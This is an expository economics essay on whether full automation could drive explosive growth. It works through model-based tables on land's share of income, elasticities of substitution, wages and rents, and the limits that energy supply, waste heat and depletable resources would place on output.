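Regulation can delay automation or forbid it permanently, with different effects on growth. A law that reserved a few per cent of tasks for people forever would correspond to the second long-run case of Jones and Tonetti, which looks like the others for 75 years under the historical pattern. A licensing rule that delayed automation in many industries by ten years would affect the distant future less than the law would, but the next two decades much more. It would also slow the feedback from output to research. None of these models predicts which rules governments will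 adopt, so their dates are best read as conditional on firms being free to automate and doing so promptly.

### How little the 2026 figures can tell us

Korinek and colleagues estimate that by mid-2026 AI affected about 14% of labour's tasks, and that people used it for about 10% of the work within those tasks. Multiplying the two figures implies that AI took part in only about 1.4% of labour's work. Both estimates are rough. The first comes from the use of Claude, one company's AI model, and counts assistance as half of full automation. The second comes from US Census Bureau surveys that ask firms whether they use AI, not how much of their work they do with it.

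The table uses the growth paths in their paper to estimate how soon the three scenarios would separate.

| | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labour's tasks done with AI, mid-2026 | 1.4% | 1.4% | 1.4% |
| Labour's tasks done with AI, start of 2028 | 2.2% | 3.9% | 7.5% |
| Total productivity gain, mid-2026 | 0.2% | 0.3% | 0.3% |
| Total productivity gain, start of 2028 | 0.4% | 0.8% | 2.4% |
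| Total productivity gain, start of 2030 | 0.7% | 3% | 13% |

In mid-2026 the productivity gains differ by only about a tenth of a percentage point, which is smaller than ordinary revisions to official statistics. For example, the economist Erik Brynjolfsson saw evidence that AI was already raising US productivity when new figures lowered 2025 payroll growth by about 403,000 jobs. If output is unchanged, that revision raises output per worker by about a quarter of a per cent, roughly the entire effect of AI in the table. A gain from AI of this size could be in the data, but nobody could reliably distinguish it from a revision or a good year.

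Labour market data do not settle the question either. Korinek and colleagues describe AI's effects on the labour market as relatively muted so far, with mixed evidence on starting wages in the most exposed occupations. They point out that this is consistent both with a future in which AI never matters much and with the first years of an extreme one. Brookings' *Research on AI and the labor market is still in the first inning* predicts that any lasting effect will take years to appear in employment, output or productivity data.

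The amount of work people do with AI should separate the scenarios sooner than productivity does. By early 2028, that amount would be more than three times as high in the extreme scenario as in the modest one, while productivity in the modest and substantial scenarios would still differ by less than half a percentage point. Over the next two years, a survey of the hours of work done with AI, and how much of that work needed no person, would therefore be more informative than another quarter of GDP figures.

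## Does a fixed supply of land stop growth?

For most of history, the supply of farmland limited how many people an economy could feed and how well they could live. Thomas Malthus argued in 1798 that higher incomes would lead to more births and fewer deaths until the larger population had used up the gain. David Ricardo added that a growing population has to farm worse land, which raises the rent on good land. Landowners therefore received a large part of income. Weil and Wilde's *How Relevant is Malthus for Economic Development Today?* cites growth models that put land's share at about 30% of output before the Industrial Revolution and 45% in British farming in 1850. Today all natural resources together earn less than 5% of world income. Richer people spend a smaller part of their income on food, and fertiliser, machinery and better seeds let farmers grow more on each field.

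Full automation could make land important again. If investment can add machines that do any kind of work, labour no longer limits output, which leaves land as the input that investment cannot expand.

### Land in the place of labour

Trammell and Korinek add land to a fully automated economy with the formula

Y = A × F(K, L)^α × W^(1 − α)

W is the amount of land, 1 − α is land's share of income, and A is total factor productivity (TFP). F combines machines and workers, and in the long run it grows as fast as the stock of machines because machines can replace workers. The elasticity of substitution (σ) between land and everything else is 1.

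If the economy invests a constant share of its output, machines eventually grow at the same rate as output, which we can call g. Land does not grow at all. Output growth is therefore TFP growth plus α times the growth of machines:

g = g_A + α × g, which gives g = g_A / (1 − α)

When land is the fixed input, long-run growth equals TFP growth divided by land's share of income, because higher output leads to more machines, which raise output further, as in Zeira's model. If land earns 5% of income, a discovery that raises TFP by 1% eventually raises output by about 20%. If labour is the fixed input instead and earns two thirds of income, the same discovery eventually raises output by only 1.5%.

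| Fixed input's share of income | Long-run growth if TFP grows 1% a year | Output multiple if TFP doubles |
|---|---|---|
| 67% (labour without automation) | 1.5% | 2.8 |
| 33% | 3% | 8 |
| 20% | 5% | 32 |
| 10% | 10% | 1,024 |
| 5% | 20% | about 1 million |
| 3% | 33% | about 10 billion |

The exact share of income that goes to fixed inputs matters a great deal when it is small. Hanson's exponents, for example, leave 23% of income for fixed inputs, so his automated economy grows only 4.3% a year when computer prices are constant and technology improves by 1% a year.

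Land also affects whether growth keeps accelerating. Steady improvements in machines make growth accelerate forever without land, but with any positive land share, steady TFP growth leads to a constant growth rate. Trammell and Korinek call this a technicality when the share is small, because the constant rate can be very high.

However, an economy can take a long time to reach that rate. Suppose that TFP grows 1% a year, land earns 5% of income, and the economy saves 20% of its output and loses 5% of its machines to wear each year. If a dollar of machinery yields 29 cents of output a year, as US capital does, growth starts at 1.8% and reaches only about 8% after a century. If a dollar of machinery yields $2, growth starts at 34% and falls to 26% after fifty years. Growth eventually approaches 20% in both cases. The cost of the first machines therefore matters more than the land share for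 growth within a lifetime.

### How large output could become

If technology stops improving, output in this model has a ceiling. As machines multiply, each has less land to work with and produces less. Eventually the economy's savings are only just enough to replace the machines that wear out. If s is the saving rate and d is the fraction of machines lost each year, final output is

Y = W × A^(1/(1 − α)) × (s/d)^(α/(1 − α))

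At a 5% land share, the exponent on TFP (A) is 20, so doubling TFP multiplies final output by 2^20, or about a million. At a 20% share, it multiplies final output by 32. Doubling the saving rate multiplies final output by 2^19, or about 520,000, at a 5% share and by 16 at a 20% share.

Most of a millionfold gain would take centuries to arrive. Suppose an economy with a 5% land share has reached its ceiling, and TFP then doubles. If capital wears out at 5% a year, output reaches ten times its old level after about 37 years and a hundred times after about 104 years, but takes about a thousand years to reach half a million times the old level. With a 20% land share, output reaches 16 times its old level, halfway to its new ceiling, after about 115 years.

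The next table shows how land would slow an economy that starts with very productive machines. Technology is constant, and a dollar of machinery at first yields $2 of output a year. The economy again saves 20% of its output and loses 5% of its machinery to wear each year. Without land, it would grow by 35% a year indefinitely.

| Land's share | Growth at first | Growth at 100 times the output | Growth at 1,000 times | Final output multiple |
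|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 33% | 25% | 22% | about 10¹⁷ |
| 10% | 32% | 17% | 12% | 130 million |
| 20% | 28% | 6% | 2% | 4,100 |
| 33% | 23% | never gets there | never gets there | 64 |

If land's share is 5%, it delays a hundredfold increase in output by only about three years. At 20%, growth is nearly over by the time output has risen a thousandfold. At a third, even a hundredfold increase is impossible without better technology.

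The figure of 10¹⁷ means only that land itself puts no practical limit on output if σ is 1 and land's share stays near 5%. Both conditions are open to question. The figure is not a forecast, because an economy would run out of energy, materials or places to release its heat long before reaching it.

### If other inputs cannot replace land

In 2019 Anton Korinek and the economist Joseph Stiglitz discussed the case where land and everything else are complements, with σ below 1. As machines multiply, land becomes relatively scarcer, and its share of income rises instead of staying constant. As that share approaches 100%, further machines add almost nothing to output, and growth stops even though machines can do all the work.

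The formula for making some tasks free also gives the ceiling in this case, with land as the only input that does not increase. If land earns 5% of income today, output can rise at most by a factor of 20^(σ/(1 − σ)). The table gives this ceiling and other results for the same starting share.

| | σ = 0.3 | σ = 0.5 | σ = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ceiling on output, as a multiple of today's | 3.6 | 20 | 8,000 |
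| Land's share once output has doubled | 25% | 10% | 6% |
| Output multiple at which growth stops accelerating | 2.2 | 6.4 | 260 |
| Ceiling after 50 years of 3% annual progress in using land | 16 | 88 | 35,000 |

Land would prevent a fourfold increase in output if σ were 0.3, but would still allow a thousandfold increase if σ were 0.75. At σ = 1, there is no ceiling of this kind. A modest change in σ can therefore matter more than any plausible error in the land share.

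The third row concerns an economy that has also automated research. At σ = 1, the condition for explosive growth holds unless land's share is above the research ratio λ/β. Bloom and his co-authors estimate this ratio at about a third, and Ekerdt and Wu estimate it at 0.6. A land share of 5% is far below both estimates. But if σ is below 1 and research improves only machines, land's share rises with output and eventually exceeds λ/β. Trammell and Korinek infer that automating production and research soon would still bring a substantial period of accelerating growth. The length of that period depends on σ. At σ = 0.3, the acceleration would end when output had little more than doubled.

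Research can also make land more productive, as it has by raising crop yields. Trammell and Korinek represent this with a technology term Z that multiplies land. When land is a complement and machines are plentiful, output is approximately Z × W, so the economy eventually grows only as fast as people or machines make land more productive. The last row of the table shows the ceiling if Z grows 3% a year, the recent growth rate of the world economy. At σ = 0.5, the ceiling rises from 20 to 88 times today's output in fifty years.

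Automated research could raise Z faster than that for a while. But if the difficulty of finding new ideas rises fast enough (λ/β below 1), progress in using land eventually slows, and so does growth. So in this model, an economy that has automated both production and research can still end up growing slowly.

### Evidence on σ and on land's share

In *The long-run relationship between per capita incomes and population size*, Eden and Kuruc (2023) infer σ from the share of world income that goes to natural resources. Since 1970, labour and capital have grown much faster than the use of farmland, timber, fresh water and wild fish. If σ were below 1, the income share of these scarcer inputs should have risen. The share shows no trend, though it has varied between roughly 2% and 8%, and it was about 3% in 2019. Eden and Kuruc therefore set σ at 1.

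If labour and capital together tripled relative to natural resources, and resources initially earned 3% of income, the resource share would rise to 29% at σ = 0.3 or 8.5% at σ = 0.5, and would fall to 1.8% at σ = 2. The actual share has not risen by anything like the amount implied by σ = 0.3. It has ranged widely enough to include the other two results, mostly because of fossil fuel prices, so this evidence counts more clearly against σ = 0.3 than against 0.5 or 2. The share without fossil fuels is steadier and also has no trend, which makes a value as low as 0.5 less likely.

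However, progress in using resources could have hidden a low σ. Eden and Kuruc cite work by John Hassler and co-authors in which resources are strong complements over short periods, but their share of income stays flat because scarcity leads researchers to find ways to use less of them. Trammell and Korinek note that estimates of σ between energy or other resources and the remaining inputs are often well below 1 over short periods and higher over longer ones. They suspect that the resource share has stayed low only because this kind of technology kept improving. To offset complementarity completely, Z would have had to grow as fast as the effective supply of labour. In an economy growing by 30% a year, it would have to improve ten times as fast as it has in a world economy growing by 3%.

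Some estimates of σ are above 1. William Nordhaus and James Tobin, using US data for 1909 to 1958, put σ between land and a combination of labour and capital at 2.02. Weil and Wilde compare countries instead. Natural resources earn about 30% of income in many developing countries but far less in rich ones. If rich countries differ mainly in having more capital, skills and technology, this implies that σ is above 1. Most of their estimates lie between 1.7 and 2.6. At σ = 2, land would never cap output, and its share of income would fall towards zero.

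But their method gives unstable results, including one estimate of 11.5 and one of −13.4, which is impossible. Rich countries can also import food and minerals, whereas the world as a whole cannot. And some of the decline in land's share comes from changes in what people buy as they get richer, not from replacing land in production. Overall, the evidence supports a σ of about 1 for changes as large as those of the past fifty years. The economy grew about fourfold in that time, so this evidence is a weak basis for predicting what would happen if it grew a hundredfold.

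The estimated resource share may also be too low, because Eden and Kuruc count cropland and pasture but not the land under cities. If people spend a fifth of their income on housing, and land accounts for 35% of the cost of housing, residential land earns 7% of income. Adding this to a resource share of 5% gives 12%. Long-run growth would then be about eight times TFP growth instead of twenty times, and doubling TFP would multiply final output by about 320 instead of a million. A share of 12% is still too small to block explosive growth at σ = 1.

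Income shares also leave out anything without a price. Nobody pays for rainfall, pollination by wild insects or the atmosphere's capacity to absorb carbon dioxide, so an economy could depend heavily on them even if recorded resource income were zero. Eden and Kuruc extend their model to include the general health of nature, but assume that people use it sustainably. That assumption is much less safe for an economy that might double every few years than for one that grows 3% a year.

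Eden and Kuruc study whether a larger population makes each person richer or poorer in the long run. More people have more ideas but must share the same resources, so each person becomes richer if λ/β is larger than the resource share. The same comparison determines whether land blocks explosive growth at σ = 1. The ratio is about 0.3 and the share is about 0.03, so the gain from more ideas far outweighs the loss from sharing resources. Eden and Kuruc calculate that a 1% larger population would raise income per person by 0.17% to 0.8%, and that the resource share would have to rise about tenfold to reverse the result.

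### Room to build

Cities and other built-up areas cover about 1.5 million of the 100 million square kilometres of habitable land. Erdil and Besiroglu take this as evidence that the economy could expand roughly a hundredfold even if every unit of output needed as much built-up land as it does now. The ratio is closer to 67, and an economy growing 30% a year would expand that much in 16 years. So limited space would not prevent a period of explosive growth, but it could end one fairly soon.

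Using all of that land would mean building over forests and farms. People would resist this, and it would leave nowhere to grow food outdoors. But machines do not need habitable land, so factories and data centres could stand in deserts. Most of a factory's output does not depend on being near a city. Urban land is expensive mainly because people want to be close to jobs, shops and one another, so its scarcity may have little effect on an automated steelworks.

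Erdil and Besiroglu also make a rough historical estimate. Growth has sped up about 30-fold since the first farming societies, and they count one new bottleneck in that time, which appeared when population stopped growing in step with income. From this they calculate a 40% chance that another would appear before growth sped up another tenfold. After looking at land, energy and capital in detail, they put the chance well below 40%. One bottleneck in ten thousand years is very little data, so the 40% figure mostly reflects the rule they use to turn it into a probability.

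Taller buildings reduce the need for land. In *The production function of housing*, Combes, Duranton and Gobillon (2021) found that for new single-family homes in France, the elasticity of substitution (σ) between land and capital is close to 1, and that 1% more capital on the same plot yields about 0.65% more housing. Ahlfeldt and McMillen (2014) estimated a similar σ from data on Berlin, Chicago and Pittsburgh, and concluded that many earlier estimates were too low.

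If the French formula held for much larger changes, ten times as much housing on the same land would require 35 times as much capital, or 3.5 times as much per unit of housing as today. A hundred times as much housing would require about 1,200 times as much capital, or 12 times as much per unit. A society whose machines had made capital a hundred times more plentiful could supply that much per unit. But the data come from family houses, so they are weak evidence about towers with hundreds of floors.

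Building technology has also improved the use of land. *Tall buildings and land values* (Ahlfeldt and McMillen, 2018) uses Chicago land prices from 1870 to 2010 to show that developers responded more and more strongly to high land prices by building higher. It links the change to better construction methods, which amount to a rise in Z. But *Housing supply and housing affordability* (Baum-Snow and Duranton, 2025) describes productivity in the construction sector as stagnant or declining, so Z may not keep up with the rest of the economy. Robots that build cheaply could change this, but building upwards doesn't help solar farms or open-air crops, because the amount of sunlight that falls on a plot is fixed.

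Zoning rules can make land scarce long before it physically runs out. When a city caps the floor space on a plot, developers who reach the cap cannot replace land with capital there at any price. Suppose that housing accounts for a fifth of spending and that machines increase everything else a hundredfold, while the rules let the quantity of housing only double in one case and rise tenfold in another. Here σ is the elasticity of substitution between housing and other goods.

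| Total output multiple | σ = 0.5 | σ = 1 | σ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Housing doubles | 9 | 46 | 69 |
| Housing rises tenfold | 36 | 63 | 75 |

At σ = 0.5, allowing the larger increase in housing would nearly quadruple total output. If housing only doubled, people would spend 93% of their income on it. Such high prices would give governments a strong reason to relax the rules, but current homeowners would have an equally strong reason to oppose the change.

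### Rents and wages

When σ is 1, land's share of income stays constant, so total rents rise in proportion to output. But wages fall if each worker is a perfect substitute for a certain number of machines, because the wage then depends on what one more machine can produce, which declines as machines are added to the same land. The table shows an economy in which land starts at 5% of income and output has risen tenfold since full automation solely because there are more machines.

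| | σ = 0.5 | σ = 1 | σ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rent on a plot of land | 100 times higher | 10 times higher | 3 times higher |
| Land's share of income | 50% | 5% | 1.6% |
| Wages | 72% lower | 11% lower | 3% lower |

Without land in the model, wages would have stayed constant. Even a small land share makes them fall, although it hardly affects growth at σ = 1. Machines drive wages down by crowding the land, as Malthus expected extra people to do.

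Technical progress can offset the decline in wages, depending on what it improves. In Trammell and Korinek's model, TFP growth in the long run raises wages exactly as fast as the growing stock of machines lowers them, so wages stagnate while output and rents grow quickly. If progress improves only machines, wages fall towards zero when machines are perfect substitutes for people. When machines are close but imperfect substitutes, wages rise only if land's share is smaller than 1/σ, where σ is now the elasticity of substitution between machines and workers. Wages therefore rise only if σ is below 20 when land's share is 5%, or below 5 when it is 20%.

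The same formulas apply if the scarce input is a rare skill instead of land. Trammell and Korinek point to a model by David Hémous and Morten Olsen that explains rising wage inequality this way. Workers with skills that machines cannot supply earn something like a rent, while machines hold down the pay of everyone else.

Whether automation makes land more expensive also depends on how much more people buy when goods get cheaper. *Abundance Is an Expenditure Condition* (Song, 2026) models an economy with an automated good, a fixed good such as land, and a third good that serves as the unit of account and as the raw material for the automated good. If the price of the automated good halves and people buy less than twice as much of it, they spend less on it and use the savings to bid up the price of land. If they buy more than twice as much, they have less to spend on land and its price falls.

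This seems to contradict the growth models, in which land rents always rise with output, mostly because Song measures rent in units of the third good, whose total supply is fixed. Land can become far more expensive when measured in automated goods, even if its price in Song's units falls. A year's rent could buy many more robots than before, but not necessarily more of anything that machines cannot make.

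Rising rents benefit whoever owns the land. In one of Song's simulations, dividing land equally halves inequality in access to land, because the people with the most land also have the most other wealth. In another, the people with the most land have the least of everything else, and equal division creates inequality where there was none. Land reform could therefore help or harm poorer people, depending on what else they own.

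A land tax would avoid the need to redistribute the land itself. *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (2026) discusses taxing land and energy because AI needs both and owners cannot easily move land abroad. The paper predicts that the long-run effects would resemble those of a capital tax. That seems right for energy, since power plants are capital too, but a tax on land rent has an advantage. A capital tax may lead investors to build fewer machines, whereas even a heavy tax on land rent does not reduce the amount of land. In an economy a hundred times larger than today's, a tax that took all of land's 5% share would raise five times as much as the whole economy now produces.

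## How much output could energy and materials support?

Investment can increase the supply of energy, unlike that of land. An automated economy could still run short of energy for years if power plants and cables took too long to build. Much later, the economy could reach limits set by sunlight, heat or the number of atoms within reach, which no investment can raise. Today's shortage of power for data centres comes from slow construction, so it is almost no evidence of how large an economy could eventually become.

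### Data centres and the grid

The International Energy Agency (IEA) expects data centres to double their electricity use from 485 terawatt-hours (TWh) in 2025 to about 950 TWh in 2030. Data centres built for AI will triple theirs, according to the IEA's *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly*. The IEA's *Global electricity demand growth set to accelerate* (2026) puts world electricity use in 2025 at 28,600 TWh, so data centres used about 1.7% of that total. Their share of all energy was 0.3%, because most energy is still fuel burned in engines, boilers and furnaces.

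Heavy investment does not guarantee data centres a quick grid connection. Five technology companies invested more than $400 billion in 2025, yet US developers face such long waits for the grid that many plan to burn gas on site. The IEA calculates that such a site needs 30% to 70% more generating capacity than the data centre draws, because its power supply must not be interrupted and its demand varies quickly. Gas turbines are also scarce after orders rose 70% in 2025. Developers have started clearing land or building at only about a fifth of these on-site gas projects. The engineering institution IET reports that 140 proposed data centres in Britain could together need 50 gigawatts, 5 gigawatts more than the country's current peak demand, though developers will probably never build some of them.

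The world is adding much more electricity each year than new data centre demand requires. The IEA's *Electricity demand is set to grow strongly through 2030* forecasts that renewable output will rise by about 1,000 TWh a year, whereas data centres will need roughly 93 TWh more each year. The constraint is a local shortage of grid connections, turbines and transformers. The IEA thinks this shortage makes the fastest forecasts for the next few years less likely, but it sees room for higher growth after 2030.

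These forecasts assume that AI changes the economy only modestly. The IEA estimates that AI-driven growth would raise world energy demand by 1% to 4% by 2035. An economy growing 30% a year would need far more. Solar power is the only large source that has recently grown that fast. It grew 30% in 2025 and supplied 8.7% of electricity, according to the Energy Institute's *Statistical Review of World Energy 2026* (2026). This electricity was about 1.6% of the world's energy supply. If solar kept growing by 30% a year, it would match today's entire energy supply after 16 years and reach about 100 times that after 33. But in the first year it would add only about 0.5% to total supply. Energy could therefore hold back a boom in its first decade even if it hardly limited the size of the economy later.

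### How much sunlight is there?

The world's energy supply exceeded 600 exajoules in 2025, an average of about 19 trillion watts. *AI Hastens Limits to Exponential Growth* (Nachtrieb and Smith, 2026) puts the sunlight that the Earth intercepts at 5,474,000 exajoules a year. The ratio of sunlight to energy supply depends on which sunlight one counts.

| Sunlight counted | Exajoules a year | Multiple of 2025 energy supply |
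|---|---|---|
| All that the Earth intercepts | 5.5 million | 9,100 |
| The 70% that the Earth does not reflect | 3.8 million | 6,400 |
| The part that reaches the ground | about 3 million | about 5,000 |

Trammell and Korinek use sunlight at the surface, and their ratio of sunlight to energy use, over 5,000, is consistent with the last row. Erdil and Besiroglu's ratio is only about 1,100 because their figure for energy use is twice the current one and their figure for sunlight is a quarter of what the Earth intercepts. Their sunlight figure matches the average over the whole globe, 340 watts per square metre, multiplied by the area of the Earth's disc, which is a quarter of the globe's surface area. Correcting both figures raises their ratio about eightfold.

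People could use only a small part of this sunlight. To produce ten times today's energy supply, panels that turn 20% of sunlight into electricity would have to cover 1% of the Earth's surface, an area just over half the size of the Sahara. Producing a hundred times today's supply would take 10% of the surface, which would mean covering about a third of all land or putting many of the panels at sea. Panels twice as efficient would need half the area.

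Electricity also does more useful work than the same amount of energy from fuel. The world loses about two thirds of its energy supply as heat, according to the Energy Institute, and an electric car needs less than a third of the energy of a petrol car. An energy supply ten times today's, delivered as electricity, could therefore do up to thirty times as much useful work.

### The waste-heat limit

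Almost all the energy that people use ends up as heat. Coal, uranium and fusion fuel release heat that would otherwise stay locked up, and the Earth has to become warmer to radiate it into space. Balbi and Lingam (2024), in *Waste Heat and Habitability*, estimate this waste heat at 0.04 watts per square metre of the Earth's surface, compared with 2.7 watts from the greenhouse gases that people have added to the air. Their formula for the warming, with values for the present Earth, is

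ΔT = 288 × ((1 + Q/238)^(1/4) − 1)

Here Q is waste heat in watts per square metre, 238 is the sunlight the Earth absorbs in the same units, and 288 is the average surface temperature in kelvin. The fourth root appears because a warm body radiates in proportion to the fourth power of its temperature.

| Energy use, all from non-solar sources | Waste heat (watts per square metre) | Warming in the formula |
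|---|---|---|
| Today's | 0.04 | 0.01°C |
| 10 times | 0.4 | 0.1°C |
| 100 times | 4 | 1.2°C |
| 1,000 times | 40 | 11°C |
| 10,000 times | 400 | 80°C |

Using a hundred times as much energy would heat the planet about as strongly as doubling carbon dioxide, which adds roughly 4 watts per square metre. Climate scientists expect a doubling to cause about 3°C of warming, because melting ice and the extra water vapour in warmer air amplify the initial warming. The formula leaves out these feedbacks, so 3°C is probably a better estimate than 1.2°C for waste heat too. People could offset a hundredfold increase by reflecting slightly over 1% more sunlight into space, though this would carry its own risks. They could hardly do the same for a thousandfold increase. The practical limit on non-solar energy use on Earth therefore seems to be between a hundred and a thousand times the present amount.

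Steady growth in energy use would reach this limit within centuries. The physicist Tom Murphy calculated that if energy use kept growing at its historical pace, the Earth's surface would reach the boiling point of water in just over 400 years. According to UC San Diego Today, he meant this as proof that such growth has to end, not as a prediction. Balbi and Lingam find that even at 1% growth a year, the planet would become uninhabitable within about a thousand years.

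Nachtrieb and Smith, one of whom works for the rocket company Blue Origin, argue that AI could bring such limits within decades. They note that data centres' power use has recently grown 15% a year, and that at this rate the world would reach the boiling point in little more than 60 years. But this assumes that all energy use grows that fast from the start. If only data centres did, it would take about a century, and nothing suggests that they could keep up that pace for so long.

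Technology cannot beam waste heat away. In *Exponential Economist Meets Finite Physicist*, a dialogue on Murphy's blog Do the Math, the physicist explains that lasers and radio waves carry high-grade energy, whereas waste heat is what remains after people have used high-grade energy. Machines can recover some useful energy from waste heat, but only with very low efficiency.

Greenhouse gases would cause trouble much earlier than waste heat if the extra energy came from fossil fuels. *AI worsens climate change, integrated assessment shows* (Ye, Tol and Wang, 2026) adds AI to a standard model of the economy and the climate. With weak climate policy, AI adds 0.1°C to warming by 2100 if it affects growth as earlier information technology did, and 0.8°C if it affects growth as the Industrial Revolution did. The costs of climate change then cancel about a fifth or a quarter of AI's economic gains.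 With the best carbon tax, they cancel less than 4%. Even in the faster case, the economy grows only 4.1% per person in 2100, so an economy growing 30% a year on coal and gas would do much more damage.

### Solar panels and industry in space

Solar panels warm the planet less than fusion or coal plants do because the ground would have absorbed most of the sunlight anyway. They add heat only to the extent that they are darker than what they cover. If a panel reflects 10% of the light, turns 25% into electricity, and stands on sand that reflects 30%, it absorbs an extra 20% of the light, or 0.8 units of heat for each unit of electricity. A fusion or coal plant with an efficiency of 40% releases a total of 2.5 units of heat for each unit of electricity. The panel would add almost no heat on dark ground or open sea, and a more efficient panel would add less per unit of electricity on any surface.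 Solar power therefore raises the heat limit at least threefold in this example, and the area available for panels may become the tighter limit.

Collecting sunlight in orbit and beaming the power down would avoid using land, but all of that energy would become extra heat on Earth. Getting around the heat limit would require moving the machines that use the energy into space too. Computing might move first, because its product, information, weighs nothing. Machines in space can shed heat only by radiation, so a one-gigawatt data centre at room temperature would need about a square kilometre of radiator. Almost no industry operates in space today, so any estimate of its cost there is a guess.

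The energy available away from Earth includes the Sun's total output, which is about 20 trillion times the world's present energy supply. The next table shows how long energy use would take to reach each limit if it grew 2.4% a year, its average over the past 75 years, or 30% a year.

| Limit | Multiple of today's energy supply | Years at 2.4% | Years at 30% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Panels on 1% of the Earth's surface | 10 | 97 | 9 |
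| Non-solar heat equal to doubled carbon dioxide | 100 | 194 | 18 |
| All sunlight that the Earth intercepts | 9,100 | 384 | 35 |
| The Sun's whole output | 20 trillion | 1,290 | 117 |

The 30% column shows that growth at that pace could not last long on Earth. The last entry is unrealistic because nobody knows how to build collectors around the Sun in a century.

### From energy to output

Energy intensity is the energy an economy uses per unit of GDP. The Energy Institute reports that over the past 75 years, world energy demand grew six-fold and the world economy grew 14-fold. Intensity therefore fell by 57%, or 1.1% a year. Economists call this relative decoupling because energy use rose, but more slowly than output.

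How much energy a much larger economy would need depends on why energy intensity has fallen. If it fell because of research and the replacement of old equipment, which take time, it would fall less before a fast-growing economy reached a given size. The table assumes that intensity keeps falling 1.1% a year.

| Output multiple | Energy multiple, growth of 3.6% a year | Energy multiple, growth of 30% a year |
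|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5 | 9 |
| 100 | 23 | 82 |
| 1,000 | 110 | 740 |

If growth continued at its past pace, the economy could become a thousand times larger before its waste heat warmed the planet as much as a doubling of carbon dioxide, even without solar power. If it grew 30% a year, it would reach the same limit at slightly over a hundred times today's output. Automated research might also speed up energy savings, which would narrow the gap between these two figures.

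Energy demand also depends on what kind of output grows. The IEA expects AI to raise energy demand by less than output because the gains will be largest in rich countries and in services such as finance and software, which need little energy. In an industrial explosion, much of the output would instead be machinery and buildings, as in Binder's calculations. Both depend on steel, cement and other materials that take a lot of energy to make, so energy use per unit of output could rise for a time.

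### Could output keep growing on a fixed energy supply?

Murphy argues that once energy use stops growing, economic growth must eventually stop too. He began with energy in *Galactic-scale energy* (Murphy 2011), where he calculates that demand growing 2.3% a year would exceed all the solar power available on land within centuries. He extended the argument to the economy in later posts, and *Nature Physics* published a version in 2022 (announced in Do the Math's *Limits to Economic Growth*, 2022).

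Murphy starts from the physical limits on efficiency. A refrigerator at room temperature could in theory move eleven units of heat for each unit of electricity. According to *Galactic scale energy Part 2*, Resilience's repost of Murphy's text, today's models already achieve a third of that, and heat pumps are within a factor of two or three of their own limit. Once efficiency reaches its limits, further growth would have to come from things that need hardly any energy, making energy an ever smaller part of the economy. But if all the world's energy cost almost nothing compared with people's incomes, one rich person could buy it all and stop the food supply. Murphy concludes that energy's share of spending cannot fall towards zero, so output cannot grow forever.

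Many economists reply that GDP can grow without using more physical resources, because it measures value, and people may value a better song or medicine more even if it takes no more energy to make. In a rebuttal on his blog Noahpinion, the economist Noah Smith takes Murphy to be predicting that growth will soon stop because every alternative source of energy will fail. The argument about heat is a different claim, and is compatible with centuries of growth at past rates.

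We can state the disagreement more precisely using the elasticity of substitution (σ) between energy and everything else. As with land, a fixed energy supply puts a ceiling on output only if σ is below 1. Murphy in effect argues that σ eventually falls below 1, which is plausible because people will always need food and warmth. But we can't work out from this how high the ceiling is.

The table shows the highest possible output as a multiple of today's, calculated with the formula for a fixed supply of land. The calculation assumes that energy earns 5% of income today, that efficiency can still triple, and that all other inputs become unlimited.

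| Energy supply | σ = 0 | σ = 0.3 | σ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Today's | 3 | 11 | 60 |
| 10 times | 30 | 110 | 600 |
| 100 times | 300 | 1,100 | 6,000 |

If the energy supply could not grow, a low σ would prevent the economy from growing a hundredfold. With a hundred times as much energy, output could rise 300-fold even if nothing could replace energy. Earth's physical limits therefore allow a hundredfold increase in output under quite pessimistic assumptions about σ, and a thousandfold increase under moderate ones.

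A threefold gain in efficiency is roughly right for heating and cooling but much too low for computing. Erasing one bit at room temperature takes at least about 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules. An H100 chip at peak speed uses about 60 million times as much per simple operation. Each operation erases many bits, so the real gap is smaller but still very large. The IEA estimates that the energy needed for a given AI task has recently fallen at least tenfold each year. Demand has grown anyway, partly because newer uses such as video and reasoning can take hundreds or thousands of times more energy per query than simple text.

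### Resources that run out

Fossil fuels and uranium are stocks, so using them now leaves less for later. Three papers published in the *Review of Economic Studies* in 1974, by Robert Solow, by Joseph Stiglitz, and by Partha Dasgupta and Geoffrey Heal, are still the basis of the theory of whether an economy can maintain its output forever by replacing a shrinking resource with machines. The answer again depends on the elasticity of substitution, σ, this time between the resource and other inputs.

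If σ is above 1, the economy can produce without the resource, so running out only makes it poorer than it would have been. If σ is below 1, each unit of the resource supports only a limited amount of output, however many machines there are. With the equal-weights formula at σ = 0.5, that limit is two units, so a stock of 1,000 units allows at most 2,000 units of output in total, and without technical progress output must eventually fall to zero.

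At σ = 1 the resource is still essential, but ever smaller amounts can be enough. Suppose capital has an exponent of 0.3 in the production function and the resource 0.05. Each doubling of capital lets the economy produce the same output with one sixty-fourth of the resource. Solow showed that constant consumption can last forever without technical progress if capital's exponent is larger than the resource's, the population is constant and capital never wears out. If capital's exponent is smaller, the amount of the resource needed to keep output constant falls too slowly, and any finite stock runs out.

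Stiglitz added technical progress and population growth, and found that consumption per person can be sustained if the rate of technical progress divided by the rate of population growth is at least the resource's share of income. Dasgupta and Heal showed that a society might choose decline even when it could avoid it. If σ = 1 and technology does not improve, people who care less about the distant future than about the present prefer a path on which consumption falls towards zero. Dasgupta and Heal also studied how fast to use up a resource when a substitute, such as fusion power, might arrive at an unknown date.

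Full automation makes the σ = 1 case easier. If machines do all the work and the resource earns a share β of income, long-run growth is

g = g_A/β − u

where g_A is the growth rate of total factor productivity and u is the fraction of the remaining stock that the economy uses each year. With g_A at 1%, β at 5% and u at 2%, growth is 18% a year, compared with 20% if the same resource were a constant flow. Depletion is thus a small problem at σ = 1. If σ is below 1, the economy can keep growing only if it learns to save the resource faster than it uses it up.

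Energy as a whole does not have to run out, because sunlight will last for billions of years. The theory applies to particular fuels, and the important question is whether the economy can switch to other sources in time. Nachtrieb and Smith estimate the remaining coal, oil, gas and uranium at about 640,000 exajoules, 90% of it coal. That would cover today's total energy use for about a thousand years, but would last less than 120 years if use grew 3% a year and 34 years if it grew 15%. The deuterium in seawater, a fuel for fusion, would last about 25 billion years at today's rate of use but only about 700 years at 3% growth. How long a fuel lasts depends more on growth in use than on the size of the stock. At 3% growth, waste heat would become a problem centuries before the deuterium ran out.

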